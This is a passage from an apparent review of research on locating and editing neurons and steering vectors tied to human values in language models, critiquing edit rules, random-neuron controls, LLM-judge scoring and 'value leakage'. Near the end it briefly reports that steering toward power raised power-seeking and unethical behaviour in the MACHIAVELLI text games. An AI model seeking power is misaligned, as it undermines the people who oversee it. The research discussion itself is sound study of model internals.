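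Copying a head's output from one run to another would be less likely to break the model than silencing 154 heads at once, because the copied output comes from a normal run. For example, the model could answer Maria's question about the job abroad twice, once with an instruction to prioritise security and once with one to prioritise stimulation. The researcher would then repeat the stimulation run, but replace one head's output at the last token of the prompt with its output from the security run. If the model then advised Maria to keep her secure salary, that head would contribute to the instruction's effect.

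## What happens when the chosen neurons are amplified, suppressed or removed

Selecting neurons by their activity or output directions only produces candidates, so researchers then edit them and check whether the model's answers change. Most studies of value neurons amplify them, which tests for sufficiency rather than necessity.

### The edit rules

To strengthen a value, Su and colleagues multiply the activation of each neuron tied to it by 1 + *δγ*. *δ* is the difference in firing probability used to select the neuron, and *γ*, which is 2 in their main experiments, controls the strength of the edit. For neurons tied to the opposite of the value, they set positive activations to zero and leave negative ones unchanged.

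The amplification is modest. Su and colleagues write their threshold both as 3% and as 0.03, so *δ* is presumably a fraction. The activation of a neuron that barely passes is then multiplied by 1 + 0.03 × 2 = 1.06, an increase of 6 percent, and even a neuron with a 20-point difference gains only 40 percent. An opposed neuron loses all of its positive activation. For two equally active neurons at the threshold, this change is about 17 times as large as the amplification, so suppression may cause much of the overall effect.

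Suppression probably doesn't account for the whole change in scores, because Su and colleagues found that scores rise steadily with *γ*, which affects only the amplified neurons. Running the edit with *γ* = 0 would leave only the suppression and show how much it contributes.

NeVA's rule, from Yang and colleagues, takes into account whether an activation is currently pushing toward the value or away from it:

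edited *a*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ × (1 + sign(*a*ᵢ) × sign(*s*ᵢ) × *β*)

Here *s*ᵢ is the cosine between the neuron's output direction and the probe's direction, and *β* is the strength. An activation times its own sign is its absolute size, so the rule is the same as

edited *a*ᵢ = *a*ᵢ + *β* × |*a*ᵢ| × sign(*s*ᵢ)

NeVA changes each selected neuron's activation by a fixed share of its absolute size, using whichever sign moves the residual stream toward the value. Editing neuron *i* moves the stream along the value vector *v*, scaled to length 1, by *β*|*a*ᵢ||*w*ᵢ · *v*|, which is never negative. The only context the edit uses is the neuron's current activation, although Yang and colleagues call it "context-aware". If a selected neuron is active because the text contains computer code, NeVA still uses it to push the stream toward the value.

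Han and colleagues simply multiply the activations of the selected neurons by a factor greater than 1. The table shows what each rule does to activations of 2 and −2:

| Edit | 2 becomes | −2 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| ValueLocate, neuron for the value (*δ* = 0.03, *γ* = 2) | 2.12 | −2.12 |
| ValueLocate, neuron for the opposite | 0 | −2 |
| NeVA, aligned neuron (*β* = 0.9) | 3.8 | −0.2 |
| NeVA, opposed neuron (*β* = 0.9) | 0.2 | −3.8 |
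| Plain scaling by 2 | 4 | −4 |
| Removal | 0 | 0 |

Simply scaling an aligned neuron's activation can have the opposite of the intended effect, because doubling a negative activation pushes the residual stream further from the value. ValueLocate's amplification has the same problem, though its small scaling factor limits the effect.

### Scores after amplification

Su and colleagues scored the edited models with G-EVAL, in which a language model rates from 1 to 5 how strongly an answer expresses a value. They used 100 ValueInsight questions for each higher-order value and averaged ten runs of the judge. They also reversed the edit, amplifying the neurons for the opposite and suppressing those for the value. The results for Llama-3.1-8B were:

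| Higher-order value | Edited toward the value | Edited away from it | Difference | Largest difference for a rival method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | 4.68 | 2.21 | 2.47 | 2.07 |
| Self-transcendence | 4.60 | 2.30 | 2.30 | 1.80 |
| Conservation | 4.15 | 1.86 | 2.29 | 1.85 |
| Self-enhancement | 4.08 | 1.20 | 2.88 | 2.58 |

ValueLocate is compared with three attribution methods, LPIP, QRNCA and CGVST. When the model was edited toward openness to change, it scored 4.68 with ValueLocate and 4.42 with the best of the three. The tables give no score for the unedited model, so we can compare the two edits with each other but can't tell how much either one changed the model's score.

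The rival methods did surprisingly well, given that they were designed for other tasks. For each value, the best of them produced 78 to 90 percent of ValueLocate's difference. They may have found some of the same neurons, or much of the shift may not depend on choosing neurons by value. It is also unclear how Su and colleagues decided which of the rival methods' neurons to amplify and which to suppress, since those methods don't compare a value with its opposite.

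ValueLocate scored below a rival in only one of the 16 positive edits on ValueInsight, self-enhancement in gemma-2-9B, where it reached 4.28 and CGVST reached 4.32. Su and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between self-enhancement and openness to change. But the overlap is the same in the other three models, where ValueLocate scored higher, so the 0.04 gap may just be noise. Su and colleagues also call self-enhancement the only weak spot in the reverse edits, although CGVST lowered self-transcendence further than ValueLocate did in Qwen2-0.5B (2.20 against 2.29).

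On two other test sets, Su and colleagues' Llama-3.1-8B, edited toward openness to change, scored 4.55 (PVQ) and 4.62 (ValueBench). The scores on these test sets seem to confirm the result, but they track the ValueInsight scores suspiciously closely. In all 64 combinations of model, method and higher-order value in their tables, the PVQ score is 0.12 to 0.15 points below the ValueInsight score, and the ValueBench score is 0.05 to 0.08 points below it.

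The gap between the ValueInsight and PVQ scores varies by less than 0.01, but separate measurements should vary more. ValueInsight's questions are long dilemmas and the PVQ's items are two-sentence portraits, so some edits should work better on one than on the other. The judge is also noisy. The tables give a spread of about 0.1 for a typical score, and if that is the standard deviation over the ten runs, noise alone should make the gap vary by about 0.04. Su and colleagues don't explain why it varies so little. Until someone reruns the tests, the three sets of scores are best treated as one result.

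Yang and colleagues report a control success rate, the share of 100 questions on which the model's answer favours the target value according to GPT-4.1-mini. These are some of their results for achievement in Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

| Method | Share of neurons edited | Strength *β* | Control success | Fluent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | – | 6% | 100% |
| ConVA | – | – | 28% | 100% |
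| NeVA | 1% | 0.90 | 33% | 100% |
| NeVA | 3% | 0.60 | 36% | 100% |
| NeVA | 3% | 0.90 | 52% | 98% |
| NeVA | 3% | 1.00 | 61% | 98% |
| NeVA | 5% | 0.90 | 64% | 93% |

They chose 3 percent and 0.90 as a balanced setting. NeVA does much better than ConVA at that setting, but it also seems to be a stronger edit. At *β* = 0.50, NeVA's success rate was 26 percent, slightly below ConVA's. Among the settings that kept every answer fluent, NeVA's best rate was 36 percent and ConVA's was 28, a gap of eight questions in 100 that could easily be due to chance. The comparison for achievement therefore doesn't show that, at equal strength, editing neurons works better than adding a value vector to the stream.

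NeVA has little effect on general knowledge. Averaged over edits for all ten values, the MMLU score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 65.7 to 64.1 percent, the same as with ConVA. The score of Qwen2.5-7B rose slightly, from 72.6 to 72.8 percent. The edited models can evidently still answer multiple-choice questions, so general damage is unlikely to explain their new answers.

Han and colleagues scaled neurons shared by intrinsic and prompted value expression, and neurons unique to one or the other. Both kinds could raise value expression, and shared neurons often raised it more. This is evidence that either kind is sufficient, but comparing them is fair only if Han and colleagues edited equal numbers of each. The result for the unique neurons is also hard to interpret, because amplifying an intrinsic-unique neuron with a negative activation pushes the residual stream toward the prompted-unique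 end.

### Are random neurons a fair comparison?

Su and colleagues also edited 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 neurons for each higher-order value. Scores rose as they edited more neurons, but didn't change substantially when they edited the same numbers of randomly chosen neurons. Fifty neurons are about 0.01 percent of those in Llama-3.1-8B, so the result would be remarkable if it held up.

The random-neuron control may have been much weaker than the edit it was meant to match. ValueLocate's rule uses each neuron's own *δ*, which is usually close to zero for a random neuron. The rule would multiply that neuron's activation by almost exactly 1 and suppress nothing. Su and colleagues say they performed "the same manipulations" on the random neurons, but they don't say what value of *δ* they used. A fair control would give each random neuron the *δ* of one of the selected neurons, so both groups were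 amplified and suppressed by the same proportions.

Yang and colleagues report that editing random neurons with NeVA's rule left the success rate close to the unedited model's. This control edit does push the stream toward the value, but less than editing the selected neurons does. If output directions were random, a typical neuron's cosine with the probe would be about a third as large as that of a neuron in the top 3 percent. The random neurons would then move the stream about a third as far toward the value, roughly like running NeVA at *β* = 0.3. Editing three times as many random neurons would make the two pushes about equal. If the selected neurons still worked better, the size of the push would not fully explain their advantage.

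### What the judges reward

GPT-4.1-mini counts an answer as a success only if it favors the value. Yang and colleagues told GPT-4.1-mini to say "No" to any answer that shows signs of weighing pros and cons. The unedited model scored 6 percent for achievement, but many of the other 94 percent of its answers may have been balanced rather than favoring something else.

An edit could raise this success rate just by making the model take a side more often. Suppose that of 100 answers from the unedited model, 6 favour achievement, 4 oppose it and 90 are balanced. After an edit, 52 favour it, 35 oppose it and 13 are balanced. The success rate has risen by 46 points, but about 60 percent of the answers that take a side still favour achievement.

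The published examples support this concern. In one, the model is asked whether Ava should attend a celebrity chef's cooking class instead of a community workshop. With ConVA, it answers that the choice depends on her interests and priorities. With NeVA, it recommends the class and adds that Ava deserves the treat. The NeVA answer is more hedonistic, but it is also much more decisive.

The edits might also make the model more likely to say "yes" without changing its values. In all four questions that Yang and colleagues print, "yes" is the answer that favours the target value. One question about benevolence, for example, asks whether David should help his friend move even if it means missing a weekend away. An edit that made the model say "yes" more often would therefore raise the success rate for every value. Asking each question again with the options reversed would distinguish agreement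 from a change of values.

The printed judge prompt for achievement also seems to contain an error. Its last instruction is to decide whether the answer favours achievement "or reflects a strong preference for security", so a judge that followed it literally could count a cautious answer as a success for achievement.

G-EVAL may have a different weakness. It rates how relevant an answer is to a value, so it could give a high score to an answer that uses words associated with the value but advises against it. If Maria asked about the job abroad, a model might reply that freedom and adventure make life exciting, but that she should stay where her salary is safe. This answer uses the language of openness but recommends security. Han and colleagues instruct the judge to assess intentions rather than phrases, which should help. But their printed prompt for comparing edited and unedited answers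 puts the unedited one first, so a judge that favours the second answer would favour the edited one.

The measured effect also depends on the format of the test. When Han and colleagues added intrinsic value vectors to Qwen2.5-7B, its questionnaire scores rose by an average of 1.86 points on a six-point scale, or 37 percent of the scale's range. When the model answered the same kind of questionnaire in free text and GPT-4o graded the answers from 0 to 10, the scores rose by only 1.03 points, or 10 percent of the range. The two scales aren't strictly comparable, but a large shift in questionnaire ratings doesn't guarantee an equally large shift in what a model writes.

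The choice of questions and settings can also inflate the scores. Su and colleagues took their 100 test questions from ValueInsight, the dataset they used to find the neurons, and don't say whether they kept these questions out of the search. The PVQ and ValueBench would solve this problem if their scores were clearly independent. Yang and colleagues chose their settings separately for each value and model, although nine of the ten values in Llama-3-8B-Instruct got the same setting. They don't mention using separate questions for this tuning, so they may have tuned on the test questions. They also tuned the baselines' strengths for each value, which makes the comparison fairer but could raise every method's score.

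### Removing neurons

Su and colleagues don't explain why they consider deactivating value neurons meaningless. They may mean that a value has an opposite, so silencing its neurons wouldn't show which of the two the model would then favor. But if silencing the neurons made the model stop expressing benevolence, that would show it needed them to do so, even if it became indifferent rather than adopting the opposite value.

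The editing rule used by Su and colleagues includes a partial deactivation, since it removes the positive activations of one group of neurons. In the reverse edit for openness to change, that group is the neurons tied to openness. The openness score after this edit was 2.21, but this is not clear evidence that the model depends on those neurons, because the edit also amplified the neurons tied to the opposite of openness. Running the reverse edit with *γ* = 0 would remove the positive activations of the openness neurons and change nothing else. Su and colleagues would also need to check that the answers remain fluent.

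*Following the Whispers of Values* describes an experiment that removes neurons tied to 12 Chinese social values, such as patriotism, harmony and the rule of law, rather than Schwartz's values. For their method, ValueExploration, the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to write 6,000 stories per value for finding neurons and 200 for testing the model, in both English and Chinese. Each story presents a dilemma with one option that upholds the value and one that violates it. The stories for finding neurons also explain why upholding the value is right.

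The entropy rule selected 1.5 percent of the neurons for English text and 2 percent for Chinese. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, that is about 6,900 and 9,200 neurons, spread over the 12 values. The researchers set one value's neurons to zero, presented all the test dilemmas, and asked the model what percentage of support it would give each option. They did this for each of the 12 values in Llama-3, Mistral, Qwen2.5 and InternLM3 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

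In all four models, removing a value's neurons usually caused one of the four largest drops in support for that value. The drops were larger in Mistral than in Llama-3, larger in Qwen2.5 than in InternLM3, and larger for neurons found with Chinese text than for those found with English text.

Ranking in the top four of 12 isn't a strict test, because about four of the 12 values would rank there by chance. The researchers also don't describe a control with random neurons. Comparing the results with those for the other 11 values partly makes up for this, because if removing the neurons merely damaged the model, support for all the values should fall about equally. But if one value's list of neurons is longer than the others, removing those neurons could lower every score by more.

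A bigger problem is that all the stories about a value, including the test stories, come from the same two types of conflict. For dedication, for example, one type sets personal interests against social responsibilities. A neuron that helps the model process text about social responsibility could pass the entropy rule, and removing it could lower support for the dedicated option, even if it had no particular role in valuing dedication. Stories about other conflicts would test for this. The researchers say they have only begun to explore whether the neurons cause value-driven behaviour.

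### When the internal reading changes but the answer doesn't

Some experiments measure an edit's success with a probe instead of the model's output. Harada and Hamada (2026) compared the two measures for the Big Five personality traits in *Psychological Concept Neurons*. They asked Llama-3-8B-Instruct to name the trait described by each of 60 personality questionnaire statements, which tests whether the model recognises a trait rather than whether it expresses one.

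For each trait, they ranked neurons by how well their activity separated statements about that trait from other statements. They then set the top 30 percent of neurons for a target trait to the 99th percentile of their activity on statements about that trait, and set the neurons for the correct trait to the 1st percentile of their activity on statements about other traits.

Editing about 4,300 neurons per trait in layer 16 alone changed the probe's reading at that layer to the target trait more than 80 percent of the time for some traits. It rarely changed the reading to a third trait. But these edits almost never changed the word the model wrote, perhaps because later layers recovered the right answer by attending to the statement again.

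The edit changed the written answer only when it covered the whole model. When about 138,000 neurons per trait were edited at extreme levels, the model named the target trait at most about half the time. Extraversion was the easiest trait to produce. Edits toward agreeableness or negative emotionality often made the model answer "extraversion" instead, and edits toward conscientiousness and open-mindedness had little effect.

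The probe result is partly expected, since the edited neurons write directly into the stream that the probe reads. Harada and Hamada also used the same 60 statements to choose the neurons, set their levels and test the edit, so in effect they copied the pattern for one trait into the model while it processed statements about another. They report no control with random neurons, although a random disturbance should have scattered the probe's readings across all the traits.

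Suppressing the correct trait's neurons on its own scattered the probe's errors across the wrong traits. The probe chose the target trait about a quarter as often as the other three wrong traits combined. Choosing among the four at random would make it a third as often, so suppression mostly erased information rather than adding any about the target.

The model's answers may be especially hard to change in this task because each statement has a correct label. A question about whether to help a friend move has no correct answer, so a much smaller edit might decide the response. Even so, the result contrasts sharply with that of Su and colleagues, who report a shift in written answers after editing as few as 10 neurons. Harada and Hamada set thousands of neurons in one layer to extreme levels with almost no effect on the output. The experiments are too different for one to refute the other,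 but it would be worth running both edits on the same model and questions.

### How to test whether a model needs its benevolence neurons

None of these studies removes the neurons for one of Schwartz's ten basic values and compares the damage with that from removing closely matched neurons. This test would be fairly simple to run. For benevolence, a researcher would choose the neurons using one set of texts, then have the unprompted model answer, say, 400 new questions about friends and family. The model would then answer the same questions with each selected neuron held at its average activation over ordinary text.

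When removing a neuron, replacing its activation with its average is better than setting it to zero. If the activation is usually close to 3, setting it to zero puts the model in an unusual state and could garble the text even if the neuron has nothing to do with benevolence.

Each control set would replace every selected neuron with a random one from the same layer. The replacement should have an output vector of similar length and an activation that varies similarly around its average, since these two properties determine how much the edit disturbs the residual stream. With 100 such sets, the researcher could see how often equally disruptive edits lower benevolence as much as editing the selected neurons does. If none did, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the drop.

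Suppose the unedited model scores 4.2 out of 5 for benevolence and 4.8 for fluency, and removing the matched random neurons lowers these to 4.1 and 4.7. Removing the benevolence neurons could then have several results:

| Benevolence | Fluency | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 | 4.7 | The model needs these neurons to express benevolence as strongly as it did |
| 4.1 | 4.7 | It doesn't need this set, though other neurons may do the same job |
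| 3.2 | 3.1 | The answers may be too garbled to judge |

Four hundred questions should be enough to detect a drop much smaller than the one in the first row. If the change in score has a standard deviation of 1 point across questions, the average change has a standard error of 0.05 points.

The second result would need a follow-up. The researcher could remove larger and larger groups of neurons, each with its own matched controls, until benevolence fell by more than it did in the controls. If that never happened, the model might carry the value mainly through its attention heads, or spread it over too many neurons for a short list to capture.

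## Whether changing one value changes the others

Achievement and power are neighbours on Schwartz's value circle, and people who hold one tend to hold the other. If a model's values are related in the same way, amplifying its "power neurons" should also make its answers more ambitious and weaken benevolence and universalism, which are on the far side of the circle. More ambitious answers are therefore not necessarily a fault, though they may mean that the neurons are tied to a wider region of the circle than power alone.

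### How ConVA steers

Jin and colleagues' ConVA doesn't edit neurons. It adds a multiple of a value vector *v* to the residual stream *h* while the model writes:

*h*′ = *h* + *cv*

The vector is the direction of a linear probe, scaled to length 1. ConVA calculates *c* afresh for each prompt, as the smallest push that raises the probe's estimate that the text expresses the value to a threshold *P*₀. If *W* and *b* are the probe's weights and constant, then

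*c* = (log(*P*₀ / (1 − *P*₀)) − *W* · *h* − *b*) / |*W*|

For achievement, Yang and colleagues set the threshold at 0.97, which makes the logarithm about 3.5. If *W* · *h* + *b* is −2 for some prompt (a probability of 12 percent) and |*W*| is 0.5, ConVA adds (3.5 + 2) / 0.5 = 11 units of the vector.

Pushing the residual stream *c* units along one value vector also moves it *c* cos *θ* units along any other value vector at an angle *θ* to the first. For example, if the power and achievement vectors are 60 degrees apart, a push toward power moves the stream half as far toward achievement, while at 120 degrees it moves the stream the same distance away from achievement. Editing neurons has the same side effect to the extent that their combined output lies along the vector for the value being changed.

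### Value leakage

Yang and colleagues call an unintended rise in another value "value leakage". They measure it with the control success rate, the share of answers that favour a value. Here is an invented example for power:

| Model | Answers that favour power |
|---|---|
| Unedited | 10% |
| Steered toward achievement | 22% |
| Steered toward power | 50% |

Steering toward achievement raises power by 12 points, and steering toward power raises it by 40, so the normalised leakage ratio is 12 / 40 = 0.30. A ratio of 1 would mean that steering toward achievement raises power as much as steering toward power does. The ratio would be zero if power had fallen.

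In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the ratio averaged 0.673 for ConVA and 0.402 for NeVA over all 90 ordered pairs of different values. For example, when Yang and colleagues used ConVA to steer toward achievement, power and stimulation also rose.

They describe the two methods as having comparable strength, but NeVA raised achievement by 46 points and ConVA by only 22. If steering toward some other value raised achievement by 10 points with either method, the ratio would be 0.22 for NeVA and 0.45 for ConVA. NeVA may even change untargeted values more in absolute terms. If each method's average ratio held for achievement, edits aimed at other values would raise it by about 18.5 points with NeVA and 15 with ConVA.

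The problem is worse for power and conformity, where ConVA's gains were negligible. Dividing by a gain close to zero can produce huge ratios, and a few of them can dominate the average. If two values had an average ratio of 2.0 and the other eight 0.34, the overall average would be 0.67, even though leakage into most values was below NeVA's average. Reporting the leakage in percentage points, with NeVA turned down until its gains matched ConVA's, would make the comparison much fairer.

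Yang and colleagues also ran ConVA without its gate, which decides whether to steer a given prompt, so that both methods would act on every prompt. With the gate, ConVA might not have steered the model on a question about obeying one's parents when the target was achievement, which would have reduced its leakage. The result therefore compares two kinds of edit, and ConVA as Jin and colleagues designed it may do better.

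Some of the leakage may have little to do with values. The judge counts a balanced answer as a failure, so an edit that makes the model more decisive can raise the success rate for all ten values.

### Why the ideal ratio isn't zero

The ratio treats every rise in another value as a fault and ignores every fall. Schwartz's theory predicts both. As a rough calculation, which is not from Yang and colleagues, suppose the ten values are evenly spaced around the circle, 36 degrees apart, and that steering toward one changes each of the others in proportion to the cosine of the angle between them:

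| Steps from the target value | Number of values | Change relative to the target's gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | +0.81 |
| 2 | 2 | +0.31 |
| 3 | 2 | −0.31 |
| 4 | 2 | −0.81 |
| 5 | 1 | −1.00 |

Counting only the increases gives an average ratio of 2 × (0.81 + 0.31) / 9 = 0.25, so a model that reproduced the circle perfectly would have a leakage ratio of about 0.25. A method with zero leakage would have broken the links between neighbouring values. NeVA and ConVA are both well above 0.25, so the circle alone probably doesn't explain their leakage.

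Including the falls would make the average −0.11. Measuring falls requires questions on which the unedited model often favours the value. The unedited model favoured achievement in only 6 percent of its answers, so the share could fall by at most 6 percentage points.

Yang and colleagues also checked where the leakage came from. For each of Schwartz's four higher-order groups, they added up the increases in its member values and calculated what share came from steering toward values in each group. ConVA's leakage was spread widely across the groups, whereas with NeVA most of the increase in a group came from steering toward other values in that group, which fits Schwartz's theory better.

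This result is surprisingly strong. Each value has only one or two others in its group, so if leakage were spread evenly, only 11 to 22 percent of it would come from within the group. NeVA's average of 0.402 means that the nine ratios for a typical value add up to about 3.6. For power, more than half of that would have to come from steering toward achievement, which would require a ratio above 1.8, yet Yang and colleagues say that most ratios are below 1. Power may not be typical, but another possible explanation is that the group totals include each value's own gain, which the formula doesn't explicitly exclude. That would make leakage look more concentrated within groups for the method with the larger gains.

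### Ten directions on a plane

Leakage depends partly on the angles between value vectors, so several researchers have compared those angles with Schwartz's circle. Han and colleagues took the shared axis for each of the ten values, the direction that a value's intrinsic and prompted vectors have most in common. They then used principal component analysis to find the plane that captures the most variation among the ten axes. In Qwen2.5-7B, that plane captured 72.5 percent of the variation, compared with about 22 percent expected for ten unrelated directions in a space this large.

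The axes therefore lie close to a plane, but they could still fail to form a circle or be in the wrong order. Han and colleagues give a rule for choosing the sign of the unique axes but not the shared ones. Accidentally reversing a few of the shared axes could raise the 72.5 percent.

To test the order, they used Procrustes analysis. It rotates and rescales the model's ten points to fit Schwartz's circle as closely as possible, then calculates

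*R*² = 1 − (remaining squared distance / total squared distance)

A perfect match scores 1. Random points score above zero because the analysis always rotates them to the best fit. Han and colleagues therefore used two baselines, random directions and the model's points with shuffled value labels.

| Model | Points | Shared axes | Random directions | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | four higher-order values | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
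| Qwen2.5-1.5B | four higher-order values | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | four higher-order values | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ten basic values | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ten basic values | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ten basic values | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

The score of 0.71 for the four groups is weak evidence that they form a circle, because almost any four points fit a circle fairly well after rotation, and the confidence intervals for the shared axes overlap with those for random directions in all three models. For the ten values, only Qwen2.5-7B scores clearly above random directions.

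In all three models, the layout of the ten values matches Schwartz's better with the real labels than with shuffled ones. This is better evidence because shuffling keeps the shape of the model's layout and changes only which value sits where, so the order of the values is closer to Schwartz's than expected by chance. The fit is still poor, and it gives some support to the idea that these models separate broad groups of values, but much less to the idea that they place power precisely between achievement and security.

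### Twenty values and seven steering methods

Abootorabi and colleagues made a larger comparison, with 20 narrower values and seven steering methods. They placed the values 18 degrees apart on the circle, so the theory predicts a cosine of 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites. After subtracting the average direction, they calculated the actual cosine for each of the 190 pairs and the rank correlation between the predicted and actual cosines. The correlation is 1 if the pairs come in the predicted order and about 0 if their order is unrelated to the prediction.

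Four of the methods start from the model's activations on answers that do and don't express a value. For instance, CAA (contrastive activation addition) subtracts the average activation for one kind of answer from the average for the other. The other three methods, OPT, BiPO and COLD-Steer, search for a change that makes the model more likely to produce the desired answer. The table also shows how many percentage points more often the model picks the value-expressing answer from two options with each method.

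| Method | Starts from | Correlation, Qwen3.5-9B-Base | Gain, Qwen | Correlation, Llama-3.1-8B | Gain, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | activations | 0.51 | 10.0 | 0.42 | 19.9 |
| CAA | activations | 0.46 | 11.7 | 0.50 | 17.6 |
| SphericalSteer | activations | 0.40 | 9.4 | 0.49 | 17.6 |
| ODESteer | activations | 0.27 | 9.7 | 0.31 | 6.6 |
| BiPO | output | 0.12 | 8.9 | 0.11 | 6.3 |
| OPT | output | 0.11 | 9.6 | −0.05 | 6.0 |
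| COLD-Steer | output | 0.03 | 5.5 | −0.04 | 7.5 |
| Unsteered activations | – | 0.22 | – | 0.24 | – |

In Qwen, BiPO and OPT, which are trained on output, steer about as well as the methods that start from activations, but their directions reflect almost none of Schwartz's circular arrangement of values. Many different directions can evidently produce the same answer, so an edit can succeed without following the model's own representation of the value. In Llama, BiPO and OPT steer much less well than three of the other four methods.

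The best correlation in Qwen fell from 0.51 to 0.33 in the instruction-tuned version, which is a problem for neuron searches because most of them use instruction-tuned models. The CAA correlation rose with size in the Qwen3.5 family, from 0.25 in the smallest model to 0.46 in the 9-billion-parameter one. For Llama-3.1-8B, Abootorabi and colleagues report a CAA correlation of 0.50 in one place and 0.37 in another without explaining the difference, so small gaps between models mean little.

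The correlation of 0.51 has a reported *p*-value below 10⁻¹³, but that value assumes the 190 pairs are independent. The pairs come from only 20 directions, so the evidence is weaker than the *p*-value implies. Still, the gap between the two kinds of method appears in both models.

Among the 20 values, 11 pairs are parts of the same basic value, such as power over people and power over resources. These pairs could make the fit to Schwartz's circle look better than it is. But by a rough calculation, if they were the 11 most similar pairs and the other pairs were in random order, the correlation would be only about 0.14.

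The overlap in texts between values is a bigger concern. Most of the examples come from Touché, where annotators could assign several values to one argument. Its 9,324 arguments produced about 25,500 examples, so the same argument often appears under two or three values, with the same value-expressing answer each time. If annotators tend to label neighbouring values together, the directions for those values will be similar because they come partly from the same texts.

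Abootorabi and colleagues repeated the analysis with as many single-value examples as they could find, which made up about half of the new set. In Qwen, the correlation fell from 0.51 to 0.31 for SAS and from 0.46 to 0.32 for CAA. It also fell for unsteered activations, from 0.22 to 0.12, so the new mix of examples may explain part of the drop for SAS and CAA. The circle didn't disappear, but about half of the examples still had several labels.

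### Does steering spread around the circle?

Similar directions matter in practice only if steering toward one value changes answers about another. Abootorabi and colleagues tested this for all 380 ordered pairs of different values. They steered the model toward the first value, gave it the test questions for the second, and recorded the change in how often it chose the answer expressing the second value.

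They then removed two general effects from each change. Some edits raise every score, and some values are easy to raise with any edit. Suppose steering toward power raises achievement by 12 points. If that edit raises the scores by 5 points on average, achievement rises by 6 on average over all edits, and the average over the whole table is 4, the part specific to this pair is

12 − 5 − 6 + 4 = 5 points.

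(The 4 is added back because both other averages already include it.) This method improves on the leakage ratio because the subtraction removes the rise in all scores that occurs when an edit only makes the model more decisive. It also keeps negative results.

Abootorabi and colleagues grouped the adjusted changes by distance around the circle and measured how steadily they fell as the distance grew. A score of 1 means the average change gets smaller with each additional step.

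| Methods | Qwen3.5-9B-Base | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting from activations | 0.33 to 0.83 | 0.43 to 0.99 |
| Trained on output | 0.08 to 0.20 | below 0 |

With only ten distances, a score of 0.33 could easily be due to chance, but 0.99 could not. At least some directions that resemble the circle also affect other values in roughly the predicted way.

Abootorabi and colleagues conclude that steering suppresses opposing values, but the adjusted changes don't show this because they are relative to the average change. If benevolence rises by 2 points when the average rise is 5, its adjusted change is about −3, even though the model chose benevolent answers more often. The unadjusted changes would show whether opposing values fall.

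Results for single pairs of values are also hard to interpret because each value has only about 20 test questions, so one different answer changes the score by about 5 points. Also, an argument labeled with both benevolence and universalism could be used to find the direction for benevolence and then to test universalism, unless the researchers removed such repeats.

### Sparse-autoencoder features and a causal graph

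A "power neuron" might affect several values simply because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes neurons poor units of analysis. Sparse autoencoders are meant to solve this problem. They are trained to use few features at a time, in the hope that each feature will have a single meaning.

In *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used such features to study side effects in Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B. They measured 17 dimensions from ValueBench, including achievement, empathy, resilience and social cynicism. Most of these are not Schwartz values, and one, anxiety disorder, is not a value.

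Researchers identified the 25 features most active on the words "your values" in the prompt and amplified each one 100-fold. Amplifying feature 1312 in Gemma changed two answers about achievement together. In one state, the answers favored working until everything was perfect and called idleness unproductive. In the other, they warned against unrealistic expectations and recommended doing nothing for a while.

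Kang and colleagues repeated this with 100 invented roles, each with a name, gender, job and personality type, and once with no role. That gave 101 × 25 = 2,525 sets of scores. They analysed these with the Peter–Clark algorithm, which tries to infer causes from correlations. It begins by linking every pair of values, then removes a link if the two scores are unrelated or become unrelated among cases with the same scores on other values. For example, if achievement affects resilience only through organisation, the two will be correlated overall but not among cases with the same organisation score, so the algorithm removes the direct link between them. It then uses the results of these tests to infer the direction of some of the remaining links.

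The graph predicts side effects. If an edit changes one value, the values downstream of it should change and the others shouldn't. Kang and colleagues tested this with 25 new roles and new questions, and compared their graph with one that GPT-4o drew from Schwartz's theory. The table gives the share of values that actually changed:

| Edit | Inferred graph: should change | Inferred graph: shouldn't | GPT-4o's graph: should change | GPT-4o's graph: shouldn't |
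|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, role prompts | 69% | 56% | 51% | 60% |
| Gemma, features | 57% | 51% | 43% | 53% |
| Llama, role prompts | 57% | 47% | 45% | 50% |
| Llama, features | 74% | 46% | 49% | 55% |

The inferred graph does better than GPT-4o's in every row, and its best result, for features in Llama, is useful. But of the values it predicted would stay the same, about half changed. A value counts as changed if its score differs at all, even because of a single answer, so many of these changes may be noise. Amplifying unrelated features by the same factor would show how many are.

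Kang and colleagues conclude that the models' value structure differs from the human one. The evidence is weak because GPT-4o guessed the "human" graph, and Schwartz's theory describes which values are compatible or in conflict, not which value causes which. The algorithm also assumes that nothing outside the graph affects two values at once. But a role such as energy manager, or an amplified feature, could easily affect both economic and organisational values. A link between two values may therefore only show that the same prompts and edits change both.

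The features had narrower effects than the role prompts. The average role changed 14.6 of the 17 dimensions in Gemma and 7.7 in Llama. The average feature changed 4.3 in Gemma and 4.2 in Llama, even though each feature is designed to have one meaning. The narrower effects are some support for using features, although changing a role may simply be the stronger intervention.

If values affect one another inside a model, choosing better neurons won't remove all side effects. An edit could act only on power and still raise achievement, because placing a higher priority on power changes how the model weighs success. The circle predicts that steering toward power raises achievement about as much as steering toward achievement raises power, since the cosine between two directions is the same both ways. In the causal graph, the effect can run in only one direction. Abootorabi and colleagues' 380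 changes could show which prediction is right if each value had more questions.

### Value structure or poor isolation

Overlap between values could mean that the model has learned how human values fit together. It could also come from texts that share vocabulary, or from edits that aren't specific enough.

Some of this pattern probably reflects real structure. Han and colleagues tested steered models on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games that records how often a player seeks power or behaves unethically. Steering toward power raised both scores, and steering toward benevolence lowered both. Shared vocabulary wouldn't easily explain why steering toward benevolence reduces power-seeking in a game. The gap between CAA and unsteered activations also suggests that the contrast between answers reflects more of Schwartz's circle of values than the topics alone do.

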